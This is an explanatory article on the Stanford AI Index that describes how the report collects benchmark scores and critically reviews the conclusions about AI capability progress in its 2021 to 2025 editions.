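# The Stanford AI Index as a record of yearly gains in AI capability

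## What is the AI Index, and where do its performance figures come from?

The AI Index is an annual report on the state of artificial intelligence. Stanford University has published nine editions since 2017, the latest in April 2026 through its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The report gathers data on research, computing power, business, science, medicine, education, law and public opinion. Its technical performance chapter collects AI systems' scores on standard tests and summarises how far the systems advanced in the past year.

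Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters and more than 400 pages, 58 of them in the performance chapter. HAI writes the report for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. An earlier edition, Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), describes the aim as helping such readers "develop intuitions about the complex field of AI".

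### Origin and governance

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes AI100 as a periodic assessment of the field and its effects on society, meant to continue for a century. AI100 began in December 2014 with an endowment from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary, and its first report came out in September 2016. Its reports appear years apart, and the third was out by November 2026. Russ Altman, the study's faculty director, wanted more frequent data, as he explained in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017).

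Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, came up with the Index and formed a steering committee that included Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Stanford announced the launch on 30 November 2017, with funding from AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao. Shoham said at the time that people arguing about AI were "flying blind" because they lacked the data to judge what was going on. The first edition tracked at least 18 measures, including course enrolments, start-ups and media mentions, along with assessments of how close machines had come to human performance in tasks such as speech recognition.

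The committee has grown since. *AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) listed nine members, and the 2026 edition lists eighteen, with Perrault and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California as co-chairs. HAI staff research and write the report under its editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh. HAI calls the Index an independent initiative, though several of the people who oversee it also work in the industry. Clark is now at Anthropic and James Manyika is at Google, while Juan Carlos Niebles works at Salesforce and Shoham at AI21 Labs in addition to their posts at Stanford. The report lists these affiliations, which matter because Anthropic and Google both have models near the top of the rankings that the performance chapter reproduces.

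### The editions and the years they describe

| Edition | Order | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First | November 2017 |
| 2018 | Second | December 2018 |
| 2019 | Third | December 2019 |
| 2021 | Fourth | March 2021 |
| 2022 | Fifth | March 2022 |
| 2023 | Sixth | April 2023 |
| 2024 | Seventh | April 2024 |
| 2025 | Eighth | April 2025 |
| 2026 | Ninth | April 2026 |

There is no 2020 edition, probably because the publication date moved, though HAI does not seem to have explained the gap. The table shows that the first three editions came out at the end of the year in their title. The fourth would have been due in December 2020, but it came out in March 2021 and was called the 2021 edition. No year of data is missing, since the 2021 edition reports figures for both 2019 and 2020.

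The move to spring also means that an edition mostly describes the year before the one on its cover, because totals for investment or hiring exist only once a year is over. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023), for instance, lists global private investment in AI as $91.9 billion for 2022. The 2025 edition covers 2024, according to Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025).

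Stanford HAI gives no exact cutoff date for the chapter's test scores. In the appendix to the 2026 edition, it describes them as "current as of early 2026" and warns that newer models may already have done better. Charts based on Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous model answers, use data that the staff exported in March 2026. The chart that compares AI with people stops at 2025. Two numbers from the same chapter can therefore date from different times, and by December 2026 even the newest were about nine months old.

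In the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI states that it searched for results on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, up to 17 November 2019, sixteen months before publication. Yet the accompanying list of papers includes several first posted in 2020, so the sentence giving the date is probably left over from the 2019 edition. In old editions, the list of papers is a better guide to what the curve includes than the stated date.

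### Five terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In ClockBench, a simple example, each task is to read an analogue clock in a picture, and a system's score is the share of clocks it reads correctly.

A *human baseline* is the score that a particular person or group of people reached on the same tasks as the models. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the performance chapter of the 2026 edition, reports that people read 90.1% of the clocks in ClockBench correctly, compared with 50.1% for the best model.

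Those two scores differ by 40 *percentage points*, the unit for subtracting one percentage from another. Percentage points are easy to confuse with a percentage change. To catch up, the model would have to raise its score by 40 percentage points, which is an increase of about 80% over its current score.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. Similarly, if a whole class gets 98 or 99 out of 100 on an exam, the teacher learns that everyone can do the work, but not who is best at it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish among leading models, and adds that this need not be bad news. If the benchmark was a valid test of a task, saturation can mean that AI has solved the task.

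However, a flat line on a chart can have causes other than saturation. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes saturation from a stall in the technology and from a loss of interest among researchers, who may have stopped submitting results. The line looks much the same in all three cases, so a reader needs to know how close the scores are to the ceiling and whether researchers are still working on the benchmark.

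An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. An ordinary chatbot asked to find a cheap train writes advice, whereas an agent opens a browser, searches the timetable, compares the fares and fills in the booking form. Agents need different benchmarks, which score whether the task was completed. One of these, OSWorld, sets tasks on real computer operating systems. In the 2026 edition of the AI Index, the best agent completed 66.3% of these tasks.

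### How a score reaches the page

The staff first choose which benchmarks to follow. *Mapping global dynamics*, a paper from outside the Index, describes the method as tracking progress through selected benchmarks for each type of task. The selection leans towards tasks that are easy to mark. Stanford HAI acknowledges in the 2026 edition that its main comparison covers tasks that lend themselves to structured evaluation, which may not capture everything a system needs in real use. The selection also changes as old tests become less useful and new ones appear, although ImageNet, SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests) and VQA (questions about pictures) are in both the 2021 and 2026 editions.

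HAI mostly collects published scores rather than testing the systems itself. According to the appendix of the 2026 edition, its staff find these scores on leaderboards (public tables of results for a benchmark), in public repositories, and in the papers, blog posts and product announcements of AI companies.

The 2021 appendix goes through the sources benchmark by benchmark and shows how much judgement the work can take. For SuperGLUE the job was easy, because the staff could copy the scores from the benchmark's leaderboard. For VQA the team that runs the benchmark sent its own data. ImageNet was harder. Its task is to name the object in a photograph, and there was no single table to copy, so the staff read through papers on the preprint server arXiv and had to settle a series of questions:

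- *Which pictures?* They used the public validation set, since results on the hidden test set were not available.
- *What counts as correct?* "Top-1" accuracy requires the system's first guess to be right, while "top-5" accepts the right label anywhere among five guesses. The edition reports both.
- *How many models at once?* For papers from 2014 onwards they took the best result from a single model. For the three earliest systems they accepted results from several models working together.
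- *Which date?* They dated each result by the day the paper first appeared, but took the score from the paper's latest version.

Under that last rule, if researchers improved their result in a later revision, the chart shows the better score at a date before anyone had reached it. The date is likely to be off by months at most, which hardly matters on a curve that spans eight years but could matter a good deal for a claim about a single year. Stanford HAI points out that there are many other ways to report performance on ImageNet.

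The staff usually plot the best score they have found for each year or date. This is normal practice for such charts and a sensible way to show what the strongest available system could do at the time. One year's point may come from Google and the next from OpenAI, tested with different instructions and different amounts of computing, so the line does not follow any one model. It also does not show how the typical system in use performed. Every score depends partly on luck, and when many developers publish results, the highest score is more likely than the rest to have benefited from it. For the chapter's best-known chart, HAI also rescales each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline.

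The Index's largest assumption is that the scores companies report are "accurate and factual", as Stanford HAI states in the 2026 appendix. The alternative, retesting every model on every benchmark every year, would be slow and expensive. But a company that announces a model chooses which benchmarks to mention, how to phrase the questions, how many attempts to allow and which tools the model may use, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome. According to the introduction to the same edition, much of the field's data comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success. The performance chapter mentions independent tests in which models did worse than their developers had reported, as well as errors in the benchmarks themselves.

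A number in the chapter is therefore best read as the highest published score that the staff found. Its reliability depends on who ran the test. A score from a leaderboard whose organisers run every model under the same conditions is better evidence than one from a launch announcement, and the charts do not always make clear which kind they show. The Arena charts list Arena as their source, but the chart comparing models with human performance lists only the AI Index. Readers who need to check a particular data point can start with the raw data behind the charts, which HAI publishes online.

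Summaries of the report can also misstate its figures. The 2026 edition puts the share of people using generative AI in the United Arab Emirates at 64%, but *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the article HAI published to present the edition, gives 54%. The error is small and doesn't concern AI performance, but it is a reason to quote the report directly.

The Index has occasionally sponsored its own, more controlled measurements. For the 2021 edition, the computer scientist Lars Kotthoff tested programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. He took the top, middle and bottom programs from each annual competition from 2016 to 2020. He ran all fifteen on the same 400 problems, with the same hardware and the same limit of 5,000 processor seconds per problem, so any difference between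 the years had to come from the programs.

Kotthoff also used the Shapley value, a tool from game theory for dividing credit within a group, to measure how much each program had added to the state of the art. If v(S) is the performance from using the best program in a set S for each problem, then adding program i improves it by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages that improvement over the possible sets of other programs. On its own, this measure is unfair to older programs, because later ones are often improved versions of them and leave them little to add. A variant therefore accounts for when each program appeared.

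In the same edition, Christian Suttner, Geoff Sutcliffe and Perrault addressed another weakness of fixed tests, which is that they become outdated. They studied theorem-proving programs using a library of problems that grows over time. When no current program could solve a newly added problem, they assumed that no earlier program could have solved it either and counted it as unsolved in past years. They left out new problems that a current program could already solve, because earlier programs might have solved them too. This method lets the test become harder while keeping results comparable with past years, but it relies on a plausible assumption that they could not check. Both studies covered specialised software. The chapter's figures for today's large models come mainly from the usual method of collecting results that others have published.

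### No overall capability score

The AI Index is a collection of separate measurements, with no single number for AI capability, despite what its name may suggest. A statement like "the AI Index rose by 20% this year" would have no meaning. At the launch in 2017, Stanford News compared the Index with gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which each combine many quantities into one number. To produce a single score for AI capability, the staff would have to decide how much weight to give each skill, such as coding or reading clocks.

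HAI does make that kind of decision for countries. Its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website that accompanies the report, ranks them by AI vibrancy, which *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country. The version described in the paper covers 36 countries and combines 42 indicators, such as patents, journal articles, investment and AI-related laws, into eight groups. A panel of experts set the default weights, giving responsible AI a lower weight because it had little data, and users can change them.

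The resulting scores do not measure the quality of a country's best models. In the tool's 2025 release, the United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. On Arena in March 2026, however, the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one.

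## What did the editions of 2021, 2022 and 2023 conclude about AI progress?

The AI Index has no overall score, so each edition draws its conclusions about AI progress by interpreting dozens of separate charts. The 2021 edition concluded that image recognition was becoming an industrial product and that language systems were improving too fast for the tests used to measure them. The 2022 edition drew attention to the data behind record scores, the falling cost of training and the biases of large models. By 2023, scores on many established benchmarks had almost stopped rising, and those benchmarks barely measured the chatbots and image generators that the public was discovering.

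### The 2021 edition

The performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) divides AI by research field, with separate benchmarks for computer vision, language, speech, logical reasoning, and healthcare and biology. This suited the technology of the time, because most systems did a single kind of task. A program that identified objects in photographs, for example, could not answer questions about a newspaper article.

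In January 2021, researchers at Google Brain set the ImageNet record with a system that named the object correctly on its first guess for 90.2% of the pictures. The best system of late 2012 had been right for about 60%. With five guesses per picture, the record was 98.8%, above a human baseline of 94.9% that came from a single Stanford graduate student.

Training an image classifier had also become much cheaper. DAWNBench, a Stanford project that tracked training costs, set a target of 93% accuracy. One entrant paid about $1,100 to reach it in October 2017. By 2020 the cost had fallen to $7.43, a reduction of about 150 times. Stanford HAI attributes the drop to better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing.

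Most of the gain in speed probably came from using more hardware. In MLPerf, a competition to train the same kind of model as quickly as possible, the best time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020. Over the same period the winning system grew from 640 specialised chips to 4,096, so training took about an eighth of the time on more than six times as many chips.

The 2021 edition reports the "industrialization of computer vision". Companies were spending more on computing and the tools used in real products were maturing, while scores on some of the largest benchmarks had begun to flatten. The edition describes three harder image tests that might replace ImageNet. One has confusing photographs, such as a butterfly on a carpet with a similar texture, another adds fog and other distortions, and the third uses illustrations. The staff planned to wait a couple of years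 for enough results to draw a curve, but the 2022 and 2023 chapters chart none of the three.

Language tests were becoming too easy for AI systems more quickly. Researchers had introduced GLUE, a set of tests of English understanding, in 2018. Systems did so well on it that researchers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. By January 2021, less than two years later, Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human baseline of 89.8. Both scores are averages over several tasks, as Stanford HAI points out, so the model could still be worse than people at some of them.

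SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, gives better evidence of the speed-up because its two versions had similar starting scores. Systems took 25 months to climb from 67.75 to the human baseline of 91.2 on the first version. On the second, which added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, they took ten months to climb from 66.3 to the baseline of 89.5. The comparison is imperfect because researchers working on the second version could build on what was learned from the first, though such learning is part of how a field speeds up.

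According to the edition, language processing "outruns its evaluation metrics". Jack Clark of the steering committee said that the field was "running out of tests", according to VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing*. Yoav Shoham, the Index's founder, had told VentureBeat in 2019 that he doubted the value of judging language models by narrow tasks.

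GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made that doubt more pressing. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Its average accuracy across 42 benchmarks was 42.6% with no examples to follow and 57.4% with a few examples in the prompt. Specialised systems still beat it on SuperGLUE and the second SQuAD, though not on every test.

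A single score could measure a model that did one thing, but not GPT-3, which did many. People kept finding new abilities in it, such as producing a website from a written description, and Stanford HAI expected these to be hard to define, let alone measure.

The chapter's boldest conclusion, under the heading "Generative everything", is that AI could now produce text, audio and images that people had trouble telling from the real thing, at least in "some constrained applications". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for progress on ImageNet or SuperGLUE. The only chart of image quality uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a neural network extracts from a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones. A lower number means a closer match. The best result on STL-10, a collection of small pictures, was 25.4.

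FID does not measure whether an image would fool a person. The edition mentions a method that uses human judges but charts no results from it. It does print a row of computer-generated faces from 2014 to 2020, and the later ones are realistic enough to make the claim believable for faces. The chapter has no comparable test for text or audio.

Progress in logical reasoning was uneven. Kotthoff's comparison of satisfiability programs showed that the best ones changed little from 2016 to 2018 but improved greatly in 2019 and 2020. Theorem provers had solved 49.2% of a growing library of problems by 2020, but their progress had been slower since 2015.

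The staff also asked AI experts to name the most impressive advance of 2020. They most often named GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Neither was known for a record on ImageNet or SuperGLUE, an early sign that standard benchmarks could leave out the advances experts considered most important.

### The 2022 edition

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) keeps the division by field but covers more fields. Its performance chapter drops logical reasoning and biology and adds recommendation systems, hardware, robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The staff collected some of the data themselves. Their survey of 101 robotics researchers, for example, found that the median price of a robotic arm had fallen from $42,000 in 2017 to $22,600 in 2021.

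Scores on the best-known benchmarks had risen little by the 2022 edition. ImageNet accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.88%, and the SuperGLUE record from 90.3 to 91.0. With five guesses allowed per image, the ImageNet record was 99.02%, and the edition notes that there is "only so much higher you can go". This may be one reason its conclusions focus less on how high the scores were and more on what it took to reach them.

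#### Extra training data

Most benchmarks come with a set of training examples. Researchers can train a system on that set alone, or they can first train it on other data, such as Instagram photographs. Stanford HAI reports that nine of the ten leading results in the edition came from systems trained on extra data.

The chapter covers far more than ten benchmarks and does not list the ten it means. They are presumably the ones whose charts show the two kinds of system separately:

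| Benchmark and measure | Best with extra data | Best without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one guess (accuracy) | 90.88% | 87.80% |
| ImageNet, five guesses (accuracy) | 99.02% | 97.90% |
| Cityscapes, labelling street scenes (overlap) | 86.20% | 84.30% |
| COCO, finding objects (precision) | 79.50% | 77.10% |
| Human3.6M, locating joints (error, lower is better) | 18.7 mm | 22.7 mm |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 35.14 | 31.26 |
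| English to French translation (BLEU) | 46.40 | 43.95 |
| Summarising PubMed papers (ROUGE-1) | 48.25 | 47.81 |
| Summarising arXiv papers (ROUGE-1) | 46.74 | 47.15 |
| LibriSpeech, clear speech (word errors, lower is better) | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| LibriSpeech, poorer recordings (word errors, lower is better) | 2.5% | 3.3% |

BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how closely a machine's text matches one written by a person. The table has ten benchmarks if the two ImageNet rows count as one, and summarising arXiv papers is the only exception to the rule. The advantage is less than half a point for PubMed but nearly four points for German translation.

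According to Stanford HAI, the trend favours private companies, which have access to vast datasets. This inference is reasonable, although the finding is based on a count of systems, not of their owners. The trend also makes a rising curve harder to interpret, since a new record may come from a better method, more data or both.

The headline ImageNet figure, the best score with extra training data, rose by only 0.8 percentage points between the 2021 and 2023 editions, from 90.2% to 91.0%. The best score without extra data rose by 2.0 points, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Systems trained only on ImageNet's own images had more room to improve.

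#### Cheaper and faster training

According to the 2022 edition's summary, the cost of training an image classifier had fallen by 63.6% since 2018, and training times had improved by 94.4%. The figures in the chapter differ slightly. The best training time fell from 6.2 minutes to 13.8 seconds, or by about 96%. The cost fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021, which is a factor of about 242, although the chapter's stated factor is 223.

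These discrepancies are small, but the choice of starting year makes a large difference. If the price fell by 63.6% after 2018 and ended at $4.59, it must have been about $12.60 in 2018. The price therefore fell about 88-fold from 2017 to 2018, and then less than threefold over the next three years. Someone could use the same chart to show either that AI was rapidly becoming cheaper, by quoting the 242-fold fall since 2017, or that the decline had slowed.

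Much of the speed again came from more hardware. The top systems in MLPerf used about seven times as many chips on average at the end of 2021 as in December 2018. The cost figures are for reaching 93% accuracy, evidently with five guesses, since no system had reached 93% with one. That target was no longer difficult, as the best systems had reached 99% by then. The cost of meeting it had fallen sharply, but a leading model could still be very expensive. Stanford HAI had noted the year before that few organisations could afford to build anything like GPT-3 because it had cost so much to train.

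#### More capable and more biased

In the performance chapter, language systems scored 1% to 5% above the human baselines on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, and slightly below people on a harder test of plausible inference. Based on these results and measurements from a new chapter on technical AI ethics, the edition concluded that language models were "more capable than ever, but also more biased".

The main evidence for this is that a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters produced 29% more "elicited toxicity" than a 2018 model with 117 million. To measure toxicity, researchers give a model the beginning of a text and use software to rate how rude or hateful the continuation is.

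The figure supports a narrower conclusion than the headline. Toxicity and bias are related, but a model can produce insults without singling out any group, and it can express a stereotype in polite language. The two models were also three years apart, and the newer one was about 2,400 times larger. They presumably learned from different texts, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and data.

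The chapter also gives more direct evidence of bias, from experiments on CLIP, a model that connects pictures with words. CLIP misclassified images of Black people as nonhuman at more than twice the rate for images of people of any other race. This shows that a model with impressive general abilities can have a serious bias, although it does not show that bias increases as models improve.

Before adding the new chapter, the staff had written on the web page for Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) that the field of AI ethics generally lacked benchmarks. By the next year, researchers had published more ways to measure bias and fairness, and companies were putting large models into use. Both developments contributed to the change of emphasis.

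#### Games

The 2022 edition also concluded that reinforcement learning was becoming more general. It cited results on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, so that a system has to cope with situations it has not seen. The best score, 0.64, was 129% above the 2019 baseline.

In the 2023 edition, however, the best Procgen score is lower, at 0.57. The drop is unlikely to mean that systems got worse. The two charts label their scales differently, so the staff probably changed the measure or the set of results.

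The same part of the chapter states that the top chess program's rating was 24% above Magnus Carlsen's best. That percentage means very little, because only differences between chess ratings are meaningful. The useful figure is the program's lead of 699 rating points, which is huge. But computers had already passed Carlsen's level in the mid-2000s, so their superiority was hardly new in 2022.

### The 2023 edition

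The performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) opens with a timeline of 22 events from 2022 that the steering committee chose. It begins with AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that writes code, and ends with ChatGPT. The chapter then presents the usual charts for vision, language, speech and reinforcement learning, followed by hardware and new sections on AI's environmental effects and its use in science. Short features between the charts show examples of the new systems' output.

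The timeline was a new way to decide what belonged in the chapter. A committee can include anything it considers important, while a benchmark chart can only include systems that someone has scored on that benchmark. But other experts might have picked a different 22 events, and a list of events does not measure how much the technology improved.

#### Marginal gains

The 2023 edition's first conclusion was that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal" and that benchmarks were reaching saturation faster. Of the 23 benchmarks it charted, 16 had relative gains of less than 5% over the year, and the median gain across all 23 was 4%.

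Records from the three editions show which curves were flat and which were still moving:

| Benchmark | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one guess | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.0% | none shown |
| SuperGLUE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| VQA, questions about pictures | 76.4% | 79.8% | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| VCR, questions about film scenes, with reasons | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
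| VoxCeleb, recognising speakers (error rate) | 0.6% | 0.42% | 0.14% | none shown |

ImageNet and SuperGLUE fit the description well, but VQA does not. Its record rose by 4.5 percentage points and passed the human baseline, although part of the rise may come from a change of leaderboard between the 2022 and 2023 editions. VCR also gained more in the last year than in the year before.

A small gain can still matter when the error rate is already low. On VoxCeleb, the error rate fell by only 0.28 percentage points, but this removed two thirds of the remaining errors. Progress on ImageNet had nearly stopped, whether measured in percentage points or as a share of remaining errors. About 9% of answers were still wrong, and the year's progress removed little more than 1% of the errors.

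The evidence that benchmarks were saturating faster is weaker. The 23-benchmark chart compares the gain over the past year with the gain since each test began, and neither number measures how long a benchmark took to saturate. The SQuAD dates in the 2021 edition are better evidence, but they cover only one pair of tests.

The 2023 AI Index omitted both versions of SQuAD because nobody had posted a new record. This was a sensible way to save space in a long report, but it also removed two benchmarks with no improvement from the comparison, so the year looked slightly better than it would have with the old list.

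#### Broader tests

Researchers responded to the saturated benchmarks by building larger collections of tasks. In June 2022, 442 researchers from 132 institutions released BIG-bench, whose 204 tasks cover subjects including linguistics, mathematics, physics, social bias and software development. In November, a Stanford group released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) to compare models by common standards.

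Stanford HAI lists both in the timeline and presents them as the answer to saturation, but the performance chapter charts no scores from either. The chapter does chart scores over time for one broad test, MMLU, which has questions from 57 subjects in science, the humanities and the social sciences. Google's Flan-PaLM had the best result, 75.2%. MMLU was a response to the criticism that GLUE and SuperGLUE did not test whether a model could apply its knowledge across subjects.

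Individual systems were also becoming broader. Microsoft's BEiT-3 set records on nine tasks involving pictures, or pictures and text. Seven different models had previously held those records. BEiT-3's margins were modest, between 0.2% and 6.4% in relative terms, and would look like small steps on nine separate charts. Its ability to do all nine tasks was more important, but a chapter divided by research field is not well designed to show that.

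#### ChatGPT and the image generators

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the end of the year covered by the 2023 edition. The timeline entry describes ChatGPT as "impressive" and reports that it could write university-level essays and reached 100 million monthly users within months. The chapter gives no benchmark score for it.

AI Index staff asked three OpenAI models about the main achievements of Theodore Roosevelt's presidency. GPT-2, from 2019, replied with mostly grammatical nonsense. GPT-3 gave a relevant answer but credited him with leading the country out of the Great Depression, which Franklin Roosevelt did. ChatGPT produced a well-organised list with one error, about the creation of Grand Canyon National Park.

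The example shows the change more clearly than a gain of a tenth of a point on ImageNet, but it is only one question, and the staff used small versions of the older models. Their GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, while the full model had 1.5 billion, and their GPT-3 was text-curie-001, one of the smaller models in that family. Larger versions might well have given better answers, so some of the apparent progress between 2019 and 2022 may come from the choice of models.

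The edition prints the pictures that DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney made when asked for a panda playing a piano on a warm evening in Paris. It also charts FID scores on COCO pictures, where lower is better. These improved rapidly, from 17.89 for OpenAI's first DALL-E in 2021 to 7.27 for Google's Imagen in 2022. DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, clearly worse than Imagen, but the public could use it, and the edition's timeline credits it with "igniting a generative AI craze".

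Text-to-video systems improved even faster by the chosen measure. Meta's Make-A-Video, from September, scored 63.6% higher than CogVideo, which had set the record in May. Both systems could produce only a few seconds of video.

The 2023 edition covered the same generative technology that the 2021 edition had described under "Generative everything". The evidence in 2021 had been a set of synthetic faces and a distance score on small pictures, but by 2023 anyone could type a request and judge the result. The 2023 edition also warned that the new systems could confidently state false things, which made them hard to rely on for critical work.

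#### AI that improves AI

The 2023 edition also concluded that "AI starts to build better AI", and gave two main examples. Nvidia had trained an AI system to design circuits for its chips, including one that was 25% smaller than a conventional design and just as fast. Its new Hopper chips contained about 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Google had used its language model PaLM to improve PaLM's own reasoning.

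Stanford HAI predicted from these examples that self-improvement "will accelerate AI progress". Both projects show that AI could contribute to its own development, but the chapter does not measure how much time or money they saved, so the acceleration was still a forecast in 2023.

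## How did the conclusions change in the editions of 2024, 2025 and 2026?

The 2023 edition found that scores on many established tests were barely rising. The AI Index staff then replaced many of those tests with harder ones. In 2024 they concluded that AI beat people on some tasks but not on others, and in 2025 that it was mastering new tests faster than ever. The 2026 edition concluded that AI capability was accelerating and that the tests could no longer keep up with it.

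### The 2024 edition

The performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* begins its list of conclusions with "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all". By the end of 2023, the best systems had passed the human baselines on tests of image classification, visual reasoning and English understanding, but still trailed humans on competition mathematics, commonsense questions about film scenes, and planning.

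In two of these three areas, AI was already close to the human baseline. On MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, the best system solved 84.3%, against a human baseline of 90%. On the film scenes in VCR, AI's score rose from 75.6 to 81.6 in a year, against a human baseline of 85. AI was still far behind in planning. When researchers at Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on 600 puzzles about stacking blocks one at a time, it found a correct plan for only about 34% of them.

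#### Harder tests

The 2024 edition lists 15 tests from the previous edition that it no longer follows in detail, including ImageNet, SuperGLUE and VQA. The staff had found no improvement on twelve of them in 2023, and gains of less than 2% on the other three. They added 18 tests, 13 of which dated from 2023. Three of the new ones became central to the next edition:

- *MMMU* has about 11,500 college-level questions that combine text with charts, maps, chemical structures and other images. Google's Gemini Ultra had the best score, 59.4%, against 82.6% for human experts of medium ability.
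- *GPQA* has 448 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology, physics and chemistry, which are hard to answer by searching the web. GPT-4 reached 41.0%, while experts with PhD-level knowledge scored about 65% in their own fields.
- *SWE-bench* has 2,294 real problems from software projects, and the AI system has to change the code to fix them. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%, even though the testers had told it which files needed changing.

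Two of the added tests were already nearly saturated when they first appeared in the report. The best system solved 97% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 96.3% of the programming exercises in HumanEval.

Stanford HAI left open whether scores on the old tests were flat because AI had plateaued or because researchers had moved to harder problems. The new tests offered a way to find out, because their scores would also stay low if AI had plateaued.

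#### Human preference

The edition also reported that "human evaluation is in". A program can mark a multiple-choice answer but is less able to judge whether a poem is good or a picture attractive, so developers had begun asking people to judge. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023 and had collected more than 200,000 votes by early 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in first place.

People also rated pictures for HEIM, a Stanford benchmark that evaluates image generators on 12 aspects. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 scored highest for matching the written request. Dreamlike Photoreal, a smaller model based on Stable Diffusion, scored highest for image quality, beauty and originality. Human ratings are better evidence of realism than the distance score in the 2021 edition.

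A vote shows which answer a person liked, though, and people can like a confident wrong answer. Stanford HAI also wrote that public feeling about AI was becoming more important for tracking progress. That goes too far, because people's hopes and fears about AI in general, unlike their preferences between models' answers, are not evidence about the models.

#### Data from AI, and the first agents

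The 2023 edition predicted that AI would speed up its own development. The 2024 edition returned to this idea under the heading "Better AI means better data which means … even better AI". One of its two examples is Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines the objects in a picture. Meta used the model with human helpers to mark more than a billion outlines in 11 million images. Others can use these outlined images to train new models.

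Only one of the two examples supports this conclusion. The list of conclusions describes the other, Skoltech, as an AI model that generates data, but according to the chapter, Skoltech3D is a collection of 1.4 million images of real objects. Researchers captured 107 scenes from 100 angles under different lighting.

These editions also introduced a separate section on agents. Voyager, an agent based on GPT-4, collected 3.3 times as many different items in the video game Minecraft as earlier systems did. In MLAgentBench, a set of small machine learning research projects, some agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on one project, but every agent scored 0% on another that involved training a small language model.

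The concerns in the edition were mostly about how people would use the technology. According to Stanford HAI, the co-directors, Perrault and Clark, mentioned deepfakes, the effect on elections and a nervous public in their opening message. The performance chapter also covered a technical problem, citing a study in which ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in about 19.5% of its responses.

### The 2025 edition

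Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) opens its performance chapter with the conclusion that "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever". It cites progress on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench within a year of their release.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2023 | Best score in 2024 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% | 78.2% | 18.8 |
| GPQA | 38.8% | 87.7% | 48.9 |
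| SWE-bench | 4.4% | 71.7% | 67.3 |

The 2025 edition's conclusions give only the gain for GPQA. The 2024 score in the table comes from the 2026 edition, and the 2023 score is that score minus the gain. The 2023 score differs from GPT-4's 41.0%, probably because the later editions use GPQA Diamond, a subset of the full benchmark. The starting score for SWE-bench is also slightly lower than the 4.8% printed a year earlier, but the difference is tiny compared with the gain of 67 points.

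The score more than doubled on GPQA and rose about sixteenfold on SWE-bench, which makes a general plateau in AI very unlikely. The old curves had probably flattened for other reasons.

The claim "faster than ever" needs more support. A chart in the 2024 edition shows that scores on most tests rise quickly soon after release and then slow down, so large gains on three new tests would be likely in any year. A fairer comparison is with the early years of an older test such as MATH, where the best score rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023, about 39 percentage points a year. Scores on GPQA and SWE-bench rose faster than that, but scores on MMMU did not.

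The choice of tests also explains part of the change in tone since 2023. The small median gain in the 2023 edition came from a list with many older tests, while the 2025 headline came from three new ones. Progress looks faster on new tests than on old ones, even if the systems are improving at the same rate.

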